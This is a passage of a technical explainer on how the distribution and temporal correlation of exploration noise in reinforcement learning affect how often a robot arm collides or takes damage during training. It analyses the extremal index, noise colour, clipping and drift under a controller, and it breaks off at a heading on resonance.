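# How the structure of exploration noise affects the frequency of catastrophic actions during training

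## What exploration noise is and how it can cause harm

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. Exploration noise is random variation that the learning algorithm adds to the agent's actions so that it tries behaviour it would not otherwise try. When the agent controls a robot, a vehicle or an industrial plant, a random action can do damage that later learning cannot undo. How often this happens depends on the size of the noise and on its structure, which includes how often it takes extreme values and whether the noise at one moment resembles the noise at the next.

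*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) describes the standard setting, in which an agent interacts with an environment in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions or to probability distributions over actions. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to raise the expected return.

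Suppose a robot arm is learning to pick up objects from a table beside a wall. The observation contains the arm's joint angles and the object's position. The action is a list of numbers that set how far the gripper moves in each direction and how wide it opens. The arm receives a reward when it lifts the object. Its safe region is the set of states in which it does no harm. An action is hazardous if it causes harm immediately or takes the arm out of that region. A catastrophe is harm that nobody can undo within the learning run, such as a broken gearbox but not a scraped wall.

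An untrained robot arm that always carried out its current best guess would repeat the same useless movements and never find out that others work better. It has to explore, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes as taking actions that "don't seem ideal given current information" but help the agent learn about its environment. The paper lists "safe exploration" as one of five open problems about accidents in machine learning. The problem is to keep exploratory actions from having irrecoverable consequences that outweigh what the agent gains by exploring. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not push a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Engineers can often hard-code such limits, for example by making a robot helicopter override its policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and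 colleagues thought this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but is unlikely to be feasible for an agent running a power grid. They also pointed out that common methods of random exploration make no attempt to avoid danger.

### Where the randomness enters

When actions are continuous quantities, as they are for the arm, two formulas cover most of the widely used algorithms. In the additive formula the policy is a function μ that gives exactly one action for each state s, and the algorithm adds noise to it:

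a = μ(s) + σε

Here ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, one for each component of the action, and the constant σ sets the scale. Lillicrap and colleagues' DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) works this way, and so does its successor TD3, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). Both algorithms are off-policy, meaning they can learn from actions their own policy would not have chosen, so the designer can pick almost any noise. In Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, the agent's behaviour was purely exploratory for the first 1,000 or 10,000 steps, depending on the task. After that, they drew ε independently at every step from a Gaussian distribution, with σ = 0.1.

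SAC (soft actor-critic), from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, uses a squashed formula:

a = tanh(μ(s) + σ(s)ε)

In SAC, the network supplies a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for each state. The randomness enters before tanh, an S-shaped function, squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats exploration in SAC as part of the policy itself rather than as an external process. SAC rewards the policy for randomness as well as for doing the task, so training sets the scale of the noise. López and Cruz (2026) point out in *Fade to...Red?*, a study of noise on simulated robot arms and hands, that this scale shrinks as training proceeds. The arm near the wall therefore shakes most early in training, when its policy is worst.

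The effect of a very large ε depends on where the noise enters the formula. Under the additive formula, the sum can exceed what the motors can execute, so the designer has to clip it to the actuator limits after adding the noise, as in the algorithm of *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022). Under the squashed formula, tanh keeps the action within limits. With μ(s) = 0 and σ(s) = 1, a draw of ε = 1 gives an action of 0.76, a draw of 3 gives 0.995, and a draw of 30 gives almost exactly 1. In both cases, the most extreme action in a single step is a full-strength command, which may be harmless half a metre from the wall but harmful two centimetres from it.

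Lillicrap, Fujimoto and their colleagues switched the noise off when they tested the learned policy, and Haarnoja and colleagues tested SAC with its mean action. Exploration noise is thus a hazard during training, and a policy can be safe in use even if it wrecked robot arms while learning.

### Marginal distribution and temporal correlation

A designer can set two properties of the noise separately. The marginal distribution is the distribution of ε at a single time step. The temporal correlation is how well the noise at one step predicts the noise at later steps.

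The distribution of exploration noise and its correlation over time can be changed separately. A thousand draws from a Gaussian distribution, used in random order, give uncorrelated noise. Reordering the same draws so that each is close to its neighbours gives noise that drifts slowly up and down, but the histogram stays the same. A designer can also replace the Gaussian with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme values falls only as a power of their size, and still draw each value independently.

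In *Colored Noise in PPO*, Hollenstein, Martius and Piater (2023) replaced the independent Gaussian noise in PPO (proximal policy optimisation) with Gaussian noise that is correlated over time. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, which means it assumes that its data come from the current policy. The action at each step still followed the distribution that PPO expects, and only the correlation between steps changed. But more correlated noise makes the agent visit more of the state space, so two noises with identical marginal distributions can bring the arm to the wall at quite different rates.

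The marginal distribution describes the noise at a given step across many runs, so a mean of zero does not guarantee that the pushes cancel within one episode. Strongly correlated noise may stay on the same side of zero for all of a short episode.

### White, pink and red noise

The usual way to describe temporal correlation is the power spectrum. Any finite sequence of numbers is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform finds the size of each wave. The square of that size is the wave's power. High frequencies correspond to noise that reverses from step to step, and low frequencies to slow drift. In coloured noise the average power at frequency f is proportional to

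1/f^β

and the exponent β is the noise colour. White noise has β = 0, equal power at every frequency and no correlation between steps. Pink noise has β = 1 and red noise, also called Brownian noise, has β = 2.

The exponent sets how the noise's power is divided among octaves, the bands between one frequency and its double. In white noise, each octave has twice the power of the one below it, so fast reversals dominate. In pink noise, all octaves have the same power. In red noise, each octave has half the power of the one below it, so the few slowest waves account for most of the movement.

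If the noise sets a robot's velocity, the robot's position is the running sum of the noise. Hollenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a robot moving on a plane, whose path changes direction often and stays local at low β but makes long sweeps at high β. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,000 such paths of 10,000 steps each inside a square 2,000 units wide. The white-noise paths stayed too close to the centre and the red-noise paths tended to get stuck at the edges, while noise with β between 0.5 and 1 balanced these two tendencies. The paper was concerned with coverage, so a path stuck at an edge meant wasted data, but for a robot arm beside a brick wall it would mean a collision. The paper adds that white noise would do better in a smaller space and red noise in a larger one. The risk of collision must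 also depend on scale, because it depends on the distance to the wall compared with how far the noise carries the arm in the time available.

### How algorithms generate correlated noise

The common method for coloured noise is spectral shaping, which builds the sequence from its frequencies:

1. Draw a random Gaussian coefficient for each frequency f.
2. Multiply each coefficient by f^(−β/2). Power is the square of a coefficient's size, so the power becomes proportional to f^(−β).
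3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the coefficients into a sequence in time.
4. Rescale the sequence to unit variance.

Each value in the result is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so it is also Gaussian. Because of this and the rescaling, the marginal distribution remains the standard Gaussian whatever the colour of the noise.

The multiplier in step 2 grows without limit as f approaches zero, so for any β above zero the method needs a minimum frequency. López and Cruz set theirs at one cycle per episode, to prevent red noise from becoming a nearly constant offset within an episode. This setting is relevant to safety because a constant offset pushes the arm steadily in one direction. Generating correlated values one at a time would be slow, so López and colleagues generate blocks of 10,000 values in advance, one block for each dimension of the action. These values don't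 depend on where the arm is. If the next fifty push it towards the wall, the method still applies them however close the gripper is, and only the policy's own part of the action can counteract them.

An older method works step by step. A first-order autoregressive process keeps a fraction φ of the previous noise and adds a fresh independent Gaussian number z:

εₖ = φεₖ₋₁ + √(1 − φ²) zₖ

The square root keeps the variance at 1 for every φ between 0 and 1. The correlation between two values k steps apart is φ^k, so φ = 0 gives white noise and a φ close to 1 gives long drifts.

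Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise is the continuous-time version of the same idea. It models the velocity of a particle that random collisions push about while friction slows it down. *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024) gives the form that a computer can run. With κ for the rate at which the noise returns to zero and T for the length of a time step, it reads

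nₖ = (1 − κT)nₖ₋₁ + σ√T zₖ

This is the autoregressive process again, with φ = 1 − κT. Lillicrap and colleagues chose it for DDPG, with κ = 0.15 and σ = 0.2, to explore efficiently in physical systems with inertia. A heavy arm hardly responds to a push that reverses a moment later. They changed the noise for a driving game, where events unfold on a very different time scale.

Their parameters make it easy to confuse the effect of the noise's correlation with the effect of its spread. If one time step counts as one unit of time, φ is 0.85 and the correlation falls to about half after four steps. The standard deviation of the noise settles at σ/√(1 − φ²), or about 0.38, which is nearly twice σ. Anyone who compares this process with white noise of standard deviation 0.2 therefore changes both the correlation and the spread, and cannot tell which of them caused a difference. Fujimoto and colleagues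 found no performance benefit from Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise and went back to independent draws.

*Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) describes Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise as closely related to Brownian motion, or red noise. The noise behaves like red noise over a handful of steps, but like white noise over hundreds of steps, because its pull towards zero limits how long any drift can last. Its spectrum falls as 1/f² at high frequencies, like that of red noise, but levels off at low frequencies. Pink noise has no single memory length and mixes drifts of every duration that fits in the sequence.

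### Three routes to harm

Exploration noise can damage the arm or its surroundings through one extreme action, many small actions that add up, or abrupt motion.

A single extreme action can cause harm. For example, if a gripper is two centimetres from a wall, one large draw of the noise ε could move it five centimetres towards the wall, causing a collision. The marginal distribution of ε determines how often such draws occur, and a heavier tail makes them more frequent even when draws are independent. Clipping the action or passing it through tanh limits the damage to what a full-strength command can do.

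Actions that are harmless individually can cause harm when too many of them point the same way. Twenty movements of one centimetre can carry a gripper into a wall twenty centimetres away, although none of them would look unusual in a log of the actions. This kind of harm depends mainly on the noise's temporal correlation. López and Cruz let noise alone drive a simulated Fetch arm, which has seven joints, for 100 episodes of 50 steps with each colour of noise. The farthest point that the gripper reached in an episode was on average 24.5 cm from the start with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. They did not count collisions, but they warn that strongly correlated noise can drive a robot into the boundaries of its workspace. Because the arm had no trained policy to pull it back, the figures describe the very beginning of training better than later stages.

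Abrupt motion can break the arm even when it is nowhere near the wall. Noise that reverses at every step makes the motors jerk back and forth, and López and Cruz list vibration and actuator wear among the results. In a robotics workshop talk, *Exploration in Continuous Control RL*, Raffin (2026) called independent noise effective in simulation but shaky and "dangerous for real robots". Raffin noted that real systems are low-pass filters, which follow slow commands and smooth out fast ones, so much of the motors' effort under white noise produces strain but little movement. The robot studies measure abruptness as jerk, the squared second difference of successive actions, (aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)². In the Fetch experiment, jerk fell from 2.35 with white noise to 0.12 with red noise.

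Changing the noise from white to red therefore reduces the danger to the gears but carries the arm farther towards the wall. State-dependent exploration, the other common remedy for shaking, also produces correlated actions, because it makes the noise a function of the robot's state and redraws that function only occasionally.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues raised a related worry. They wrote that exploration that follows one coherent course for a long time could have greater potential for harm, since a coherently chosen bad policy "may be more insidious ...". They were describing agents that commit to a whole strategy for a while, which is a stronger form of coherence than drifting noise, and they did not measure the effect. The Fetch arm's longer reach under red noise is consistent with their suggestion.

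### Expected number and probability of at least one

"How often" can mean two different things. One is the expected number of hazardous actions in a learning run. The other is the probability that the run contains at least one. If each of N steps has the same probability p of being hazardous, the expected number is Np, and correlation between the steps makes no difference to it. The probability of at least one depends heavily on correlation, through an exact relation:

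P(at least one) = expected number ÷ average number in the runs that have any

Suppose a run has 10,000 steps, and each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a dangerously large ε. The expected number of dangerous draws per run is 1. If the noise is independent across steps, the probability of at least one dangerous draw is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. If the dangerous draws instead come in independent bursts of ten, the expected number is still 1, but the probability of at least one drops to about 10%.

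This calculation holds p constant. That is reasonable for the draw of ε, because the marginal distribution fixes p, but not for contact with the wall, because correlation changes where the arm goes and therefore changes p as well as the clustering.

The expected number of dangerous actions is the better measure for gearbox wear, since every jolt adds a little damage. For a catastrophe, the probability of at least one matters more, because the first dangerous action ends the run and nine more in the same burst do no further harm. If one dangerous action is enough to destroy an arm, training 1,000 arms would destroy about 630 with the independent noise and about 95 with the bursty noise.

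## Single extreme actions: how often they occur and how they cluster

A single action can be enough to cause harm. Suppose the arm is close to the wall and hits it at every exceedance, meaning any step where the size of the noise draw, |ε|, is greater than a threshold u.

### Expected number of exceedances

As with hazardous actions in general, the expected number of exceedances in N steps is Np, where p is now the probability that |ε| exceeds u at a single step. This number does not depend on the colour of the noise. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some Variations on the Extremal Index*, make the same calculation for blocks of a stationary sequence (one whose statistical properties do not change over time) without any assumption about correlation.

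The threshold u depends on how near the arm is to the wall, the action the policy itself chose, and σ. The result holds while these stay fixed, but in a real training run, changing the noise colour can change all three.

If actions run from −1 to 1 and σ is 0.1, the value Fujimoto and colleagues used, a draw of 5 shifts the action by half of a full-strength command, and a draw of 10 shifts it by a whole one. The table gives the expected number of threshold exceedances in a million steps for one component of the action. An arm with four components makes four draws per step, so its expected number of exceedances is four times as high.

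| Distribution of ε | Exceedances of u = 5 | Exceedances of u = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0.57 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 15,400 | 2,100 |
| The same, rescaled to variance 1 | 3,200 | 420 |
| Standard Cauchy | 126,000 | 63,000 |
| Cauchy with the Gaussian's quartiles | 85,000 | 43,000 |

The Student-t and Cauchy distributions have heavy tails. Their probability of exceeding a high threshold x falls roughly as x^(−α), where the tail index α is 3 for this Student-t and 1 for the Cauchy. Doubling a high threshold therefore divides the number of exceedances by about 2³ = 8 for the Student-t and about 2 for the Cauchy. For the Gaussian, doubling the threshold from 5 to 10 standard deviations divides it by about 4 × 10¹⁶.

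A fair comparison needs noises of similar size, so each is usually rescaled to a variance of 1. The Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom has a variance of 3, and rescaling it removes about four fifths of its exceedances of 5. The Cauchy has no variance, because the integral that defines it diverges, but its quartiles can be matched to the Gaussian's instead. Half of all standard Cauchy draws lie between −1 and 1, and half of all Gaussian draws lie between −0.674 and 0.674, so the Cauchy has to be multiplied by 0.674. This lowers its expected count at u = 5 by only a third, to 85,000, still about 150,000 times the Gaussian figure. Lowering the count to the Gaussian's 0.57 would require a Cauchy scale of 0.0000045, and the agent would then hardly explore.

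### The extremal index

Statisticians measure the clustering of extremes with the extremal index θ, a number from 0 to 1. Let the run length N grow, and raise the threshold along with it so that the expected number of exceedances stays close to a constant τ. If the draws are independent, the probability of no exceedance at all approaches e^(−τ). If the draws are correlated and this probability approaches

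e^(−θτ)

then θ is the extremal index of the sequence. Independent noise has θ = 1. Chen and Samorodnitsky (2020), in *Extremal clustering under moderate long range dependence and moderately heavy tails*, give a plain reading of the number: the largest of n correlated values behaves like the largest of nθ independent ones.

In an example from Buriticá and colleagues, each value of the sequence is the largest of three consecutive independent draws, so every very large draw appears three times in a row and θ is 1/3. Borovkov and Novak (2010) note in *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* that 1/θ is the average number of exceedances in a cluster under broad conditions, though there is a known counterexample. They also prove that cluster sizes can follow any distribution. Two processes can therefore have the same θ even if one produces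 bursts of exactly ten exceedances and the other produces many single exceedances and a few enormous bursts.

A classical result for Gaussian noise is that θ = 1 whenever the covariance between values h steps apart falls faster than 1/log h. This is a weak requirement, since 1/log h is still about 0.07 at a lag of a million steps. The autoregressive noise described earlier, which keeps a fraction φ of its previous value, meets it easily because its correlation at lag h is φ^h. The higher the threshold, the less likely this noise is to stay above it for a second step. If φ = 0.9 and the noise has just reached a value x, the next value has a mean of 0.9x and a standard deviation of 0.44, however large x is. To stay at x, the fresh noise must add 0.1x, which is 1.1 standard deviations for x = 5 but more than 11 for x = 50.

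Heavy-tailed noise behaves differently in the same recursion. Let each fresh draw now come from a distribution with tail index α. One enormous draw z makes the noise large, and over the next steps the noise decays through φz, φ²z, φ³z and so on, with the other draws too small to matter. It is still above u after k steps if z was greater than u/φ^k. Given that z exceeded u, a power-law tail makes the probability of this φ^(αk). Adding up these probabilities gives the average number of steps above the threshold:

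1 + φ^α + φ^(2α) + … = 1/(1 − φ^α)

The extremal index is therefore θ = 1 − φ^α, which Buriticá and colleagues derive rigorously. For φ = 0.9 and α = 1, as with Cauchy draws, θ is 0.1 and the average burst lasts ten steps. With the lighter tails of α = 3, θ is 0.27 and the average burst lasts 3.7 steps. So heavier tails make extremes more clustered as well as more common.

The recursion also changes the marginal distribution unless the designer corrects for it. With φ = 0.9, it makes Cauchy noise ten times as wide, so the designer has to multiply each fresh draw by 1 − φ = 0.1 to keep a standard Cauchy distribution. Large draws then start bursts a tenth as often, but each burst has ten exceedances on average, so the expected count is the same as for independent Cauchy noise.

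Heavy tails and correlation don't always produce such bursts. A designer could instead generate correlated Gaussian noise and transform each value so that the marginal distribution becomes Cauchy. Bai and Düker (2025), in *On extremes for Gaussian subordination*, prove that any such value-by-value transformation leaves θ at 1 if the memory of the Gaussian noise fades a little faster than the classical condition requires. Two correlated noises with the same Cauchy distribution can therefore have extremal indices of 0.1 and 1, so the tail index and correlation of exploration noise are not enough to determine how its extremes cluster.

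θ can be as low as 0. *Moderately Heavy Extreme Values under Extreme Long-Range Dependence* (Chen, 2025) studies sequences with very long memory and tails lighter than any power law. Their clusters grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. With noise like this, at a fixed expected number of exceedances, most runs would contain none and a few would contain very many.

### When clustering changes the risk

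If one exceedance destroys the arm, the probability of losing it in a run is about 1 − e^(−θτ). When the expected number of exceedances, τ, is 3, this probability is 95% for θ = 1 and 26% for θ = 0.1. The difference becomes negligible once θτ is well above 1 in both cases. With τ = 100, even the clustered noise (θ = 0.1) destroys the arm in all but about one run in 20,000.

Clustering therefore does not protect the arm from Cauchy noise at u = 5 over a million steps. With θ = 0.1, the 126,000 expected exceedances would form about 12,600 separate bursts, and the first burst would destroy the arm. Clustering could noticeably affect such a run only if the threshold were in the tens of thousands.

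Where wear accumulates, θ has no effect on the average damage, but clustering can make failure more likely for a machine that survives only a few exceedances. Suppose an arm breaks at its fifth exceedance, and the expected count is 1. With independent draws, the probability that the arm breaks is about 0.4%. With independent bursts of ten, a single burst is enough to break it, and the probability rises to about 10%.

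### Gaussian noise at finite thresholds

θ = 1 describes the limit of very high thresholds. At the moderate thresholds relevant to exploration, extreme values of correlated Gaussian noise do cluster. With φ = 0.9, the probability that a draw exceeds 5 when the previous one did is about 23%, compared with 3 in 10 million for independent draws.

Lugrin, Davison and Tawn (2015), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Management in Temporal Dependence of Extremes*, treat this as a serious weakness of the extremal index, which cannot tell correlated Gaussian noise from white noise. They use a version tied to a threshold x:

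θ(x, m) = P(none of the next m values exceeds x, given that this one does)

The reciprocal of θ is the average cluster size at that level, if a cluster ends after m consecutive steps without an exceedance. In the autoregressive example, θ(5, 1) is about 0.77, so the average cluster has 1.3 exceedances. The probability of at least one exceedance of 5 in a million steps is 44% for white noise and roughly a third for the autoregressive noise.

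Lugrin and colleagues applied the measure to the winter flow of the River Ray in England, with m = 7 days. They estimated θ(x, 7) at 0.33 for the flow exceeded on 5% of days, 0.76 for the 1% level and 0.98 for the 0.1% level. Flows above the 5% level therefore came in spells of three days on average, while flows above the 0.1% level were nearly always isolated. Assuming θ = 1 at the 5% level would overestimate the number of separate spells threefold.

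The approach to the limit can be very slow. Bai and Düker prove that if two Gaussian values have correlation ρ and each exceeds a threshold with probability p, both exceed it with probability at most p^(2/(1+|ρ|)), whatever the threshold. For ρ = 0.9, once one value has exceeded the threshold, the other does so with probability at most p^(1/19). This bound falls below 1% only when p is below 10⁻³⁸, which no training run will reach. The bound also applies to Gaussian noise stretched into a Cauchy distribution, for which a threshold of 5 is not extreme. The stretched value exceeds 5 whenever the underlying Gaussian exceeds 1.53, and with φ = 0.9 the next value then also exceeds 5 about 65% of the time.

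### Pink noise in finite blocks

The Gaussian theorem applies to a single infinite sequence with a fixed covariance, but the covariance of pink noise made by spectral shaping depends on the block length. If the lowest frequency is one cycle per block, the correlation in a block of 10,000 values is about 0.8 between neighbours, 0.3 at 100 steps and 0.05 at 1,000 steps. In a block of a million values, the correlation at 100 steps is about 0.54. Because correlations last longer in longer blocks, the designer cannot check the 1/log h condition by letting the block grow.

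Physicists have studied exceedances in this kind of noise. *Counting function fluctuations and extreme value threshold in multifractal patterns* (2012) compares ideal 1/f noise with independent Gaussian draws of the same variance. The mean number of exceedances is necessarily the same, but in 1/f noise the number varies far more between samples, and its distribution has a power-law tail. A typical sample has fewer exceedances than the mean, while a small share of samples has many more. *High values of disorder-generated multifractals and logarithmically correlated processes* (2014) adds that the mean and typical counts always have the same order of magnitude when correlations are short-ranged.

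The gap widens as the threshold approaches the highest level that a sample usually reaches. For N standard Gaussian values, that level is close to √(2 ln N), which is 5.3 for a million steps, so a threshold of 5 is high enough to be affected. A million-step block of pink noise should therefore be less likely to exceed 5 at least once than a block of white noise of the same length. The reduction should be smaller if the run consists of a hundred separate blocks of 10,000 steps, because clusters cannot extend beyond a block.

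Neither paper gives the probability for a particular training run, so the designer has to simulate it. The noise does not depend on what the arm does, so the simulation doesn't need a robot. The designer can generate many runs of noise with the intended block length and count those in which |ε| ever exceeds u. For very high thresholds, simple counting needs too many simulated runs, and the designer has to estimate the rate from few events.

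### Clipping and squashing

Clipping, which *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018) describes as the usual method for Gaussian policies, does not make dangerous actions rarer if they are within the motor's range. If half of a full-strength command is enough to hit the wall, the noise reaches that level equally often with or without clipping. If only a command of twice the motor's strength could do the damage, clipping removes the danger completely, because every draw beyond the limit becomes the maximum action. With noise scaled by σ = 0.1 and a policy output of zero, standard Cauchy noise gives a full-strength command in 6.3% of steps, whereas Gaussian noise practically never does.

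When heavy-tailed noise is also correlated and actions are clipped, a larger shock keeps the action at its limit for longer. With the autoregressive Cauchy noise at φ = 0.9, for example, a shock ten times what the motor can execute decays by a tenth at each step, so the action stays at its limit for 22 steps in a row. The accumulated displacement in one direction can cause harm even if no single step would. The extremal index has to be calculated from the noise before clipping, because the theory requires the largest possible value to have zero probability, and clipping gives it a positive probability.

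Under tanh, the weight of the tails matters much less when σ is large. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as near its limit if it lies within the outer 5% of the range at either end, which means the input to tanh is above 1.472 or below −1.472. With a mean of 0 and σ = 1, Gaussian noise produces such an action in 14% of steps and standard Cauchy noise in 38%. Cauchy noise is therefore less than three times as likely as Gaussian noise to push an action near its limit, although it is vastly more likely to exceed 5.

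The policy's own output can also keep actions at the limit. He et al. trained PPO to walk with a simulated leg driven by 80 muscles, using Gaussian noise and clipping, and 89% of the muscle commands ended up near a limit. When they recalculated the commands for the same states without the noise, 84% were still near a limit. When they kept the noise but moved the mean to the centre of the range, 78% were. Either the policy's mean or the noise was enough by itself to put most commands near a limit, so a high share of maximum actions in a training log does not prove that the noise is heavy-tailed or excessive.

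In *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated humanoid using SAC without its reward for randomness and added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3. Most of the policy's outputs before tanh fell outside the range from −10 to 10, so the actions stuck at their maximum or minimum. The noise had almost no effect, and exploration stopped. With the full version of SAC, the outputs before tanh stayed mostly between −1.5 and 1.5.

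Heavy-tailed noise would occasionally reverse the stuck policy's action. At an output of 10, a draw has to be below −33 to do this. Gaussian noise practically never produces such a draw, but standard Cauchy noise does about once in 100 steps. The humanoid's joint would therefore run at full strength in one direction and occasionally jump to full strength in the other.

A policy can also be slow to leave the limit once it is there. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) explains that tanh multiplies the learning signal for the policy's mean by 1 − a², where a is the action. This factor is 0.19 at an action of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99, so the mean receives only a weak correction if a near-maximum action turns out to be harmful. The paper tested a change to the training objective that restores the full signal, in the hope of helping policies that need to use the limits. On the two kinds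 of task it tried, the change either locked the policy at a limit or made learning unstable. Saturation is also common in SAC without this change. In *Beyond Distributions* (2025), 46.4% of the samples from a trained SAC policy had a factor below 0.05, which corresponds to commands above 97% of full strength.

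## Small correlated actions that add up

The methods described earlier generate correlated Gaussian values whose sum is also Gaussian. The probability that many small pushes add up to the distance to a wall therefore depends only on the variance of their sum.

### The variance of the sum

Take N successive values of autoregressive noise, each with variance 1. Two values k steps apart have correlation φ^k. The variance of the sum is the total of the correlations over all pairs of values, in both orders. Each of the N values paired with itself contributes 1, and there are N − k pairs that lie k steps apart, so

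Var = N + 2[(N − 1)φ + (N − 2)φ² + … + φ^(N−1)]

Adding up the series gives

Var = N(1 + φ)/(1 − φ) − 2φ(1 − φ^N)/(1 − φ)²

With white noise, φ is 0 and the variance is N, so the typical distance grows as √N. If φ were 1, every value would be the same and the distance would grow as N. With φ between 0 and 1, the distance grows roughly as N at first and later as √N, but it is then √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) times as large as with white noise. For φ = 0.9, this factor is 4.4.

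Suppose the gripper moves along a line between two walls, each 5 cm from its starting point. The policy's own output is zero, so each step moves the gripper by 0.1ε cm, where ε is the noise draw. Reaching a wall in one step would take a draw of 50, which Gaussian noise never produces in practice. The table shows where the gripper is after 100 steps. Each single step has the same distribution in every row.

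| φ | Standard deviation of the final position | Probability of ending beyond a wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (white noise) | 1.0 cm | 6 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 1.7 cm | 0.4% |
| 0.85 | 3.4 cm | 14% |
| 0.9 | 4.1 cm | 23% |
| 0.99 | 8.6 cm | 56% |

These are the probabilities that the gripper would be past a wall's position at step 100 if the walls didn't stop it. The gripper could also cross a wall's position earlier and drift back, so the probability of touching a wall at some point is higher. It is at most twice as high, because the noise must point outwards when the gripper first crosses, which makes the gripper at least as likely to be outside as inside at step 100. With φ = 0.9, the probability of a collision within 100 steps is therefore between 23% and 46%.

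Two experiments with nominally the same noise can be far apart in this table. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) used Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise with the same return rate as Lillicrap and colleagues, 0.15, but with settings from a popular software library that counts each step as 0.01 units of time. This makes φ 0.9985 instead of 0.85, so the correlation takes 462 steps to halve instead of four. The noise starts at zero and grows slowly. With σ = 0.1, its values at step 100 are still typically slightly smaller than those of independent Gaussian noise with the same σ, but the sum of its first 100 values has a standard deviation of 5.5, compared with 1 for the independent noise.

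For coloured noise made by spectral shaping, the slowest wave gives a quick estimate of the drift. In a block of 10,000 steps, this wave completes one cycle and holds about 61% of the power of red noise and 11% of the power of pink noise. It pushes in one direction for 5,000 steps, which typically moves the path about 3,500 units with red noise and 1,500 with pink. With white noise, the path's displacement after the whole block has a standard deviation of only 100 units. This is why red noise got stuck at the edges in the simulation by López and colleagues, where the walls were 1,000 units from the centre.

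### A controller that pulls the system back

A partly trained policy usually corrects some of the drift. The simplest model of this is

x′ = ax + 0.1ε

where x is the gripper's distance from its target in centimetres and x′ is the distance one step later. With a = 1 there is no correction, and the position is the running sum again. With a = 0.9, the controller removes a tenth of the deviation at each step. With a below 0, it overshoots and lands on the other side of the target.

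Hollenstein, Zaric and colleagues (2024) showed in *Pink Noise LQR* that, in a linear system with a fixed linear policy, the expected trajectory is the same for every noise colour. The colour does change the spread around that trajectory, and so the expected cost. The danger therefore can't be judged from the average trajectory alone.

A general rule gives the size of the spread. If a wave of frequency f drives a stable linear system, the system settles into a wave of the same frequency, with its amplitude multiplied by a factor |H(f)|. This factor, as a function of f, is the size of the system's frequency response. The wave's power is multiplied by |H(f)|², so the variance of the state is the noise spectrum S(f) weighted by the squared response and added up over all frequencies:

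Var(x) = ∫ S(f) |H(f)|² df

For the running sum, |H(f)|² is approximately 1/(4π²f²) at low frequencies. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues, 2020) derives this for a system whose velocity equals the action. Action noise with spectrum 1/f^β then produces a position with spectrum 1/f^(β+2). The sum amplifies low frequencies most, so at equal action variance, noise with a higher β moves the system farther.

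For the controlled gripper, leaving out the factor of 0.1, the squared response is

|H(f)|² = 1/(1 + a² − 2a cos 2πf)

with f in cycles per step. When a = 0.9, the system multiplies the power of a constant push by 100 and that of a push that reverses at every step by only 0.28. When a = −0.9, the two numbers change places.

Control engineers often avoid the integral. As *Linear Quadratic Control with Non-Markovian and Non-Semimartingale Noise Models* (2025) describes, the traditional approach is to use filters to turn coloured noise into white noise, so that standard methods apply. Here the autoregressive noise is white noise that has passed through a filter of its own, and treating the filter and the gripper as one larger system gives an exact result:

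Var(x) = 0.01 × (1 + aφ) / [(1 − a²)(1 − aφ)]

Correlation therefore multiplies the variance by (1 + aφ)/(1 − aφ) compared with white noise. When φ is positive, this raises the variance if a is positive and lowers it if a is negative.

| a | Controller's correction in one step | Standard deviation, white noise | Standard deviation, φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% of the deviation | 0.71 cm | 2.95 cm |
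| 0.9 | 10% | 0.23 cm | 0.71 cm |
| 0 | All of it | 0.10 cm | 0.10 cm |
| −0.9 | Overshoots by 90% | 0.23 cm | 0.07 cm |

With the slow controller in the first row, the probability that the gripper is beyond one of the walls at a given moment is about 2 in a trillion under white noise and 9% under the correlated noise. With a controller ten times as strong, the correlated noise is only as risky as white noise is with the slow controller. With the strongly overshooting controller in the last row, white noise is riskier than the correlated noise, because the controller amplifies rapid reversals and white noise has more of them.

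The formula also shows why a policy might adapt to the colour of its noise. With white noise, the spread is smallest at a = 0, where the controller cancels the whole deviation. With φ = 0.9, it is smallest at a ≈ −0.74, where the controller overshoots to offset the next push, which will probably have the same sign as the last one. This calculation doesn't penalise strong corrections. In a more general setting with penalties on the state and the noise, Hollenstein, Zaric and colleagues found that the noise changes the optimal policy near the goal but hardly affects it far away. Comparing noise colours with a fixed policy can therefore give a wrong estimate of the risk later in training.

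Early in training, the policy may push the system away from its target, which makes *a* greater than 1. The deviation then grows exponentially under any noise, but correlated noise builds up a larger initial deviation. If a tilt grows by 5% per step, noise with φ = 0.9 eventually makes the typical deviation 3.6 times as large as white noise does, so the system reaches any distant limit about 26 steps sooner.

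### Resonance

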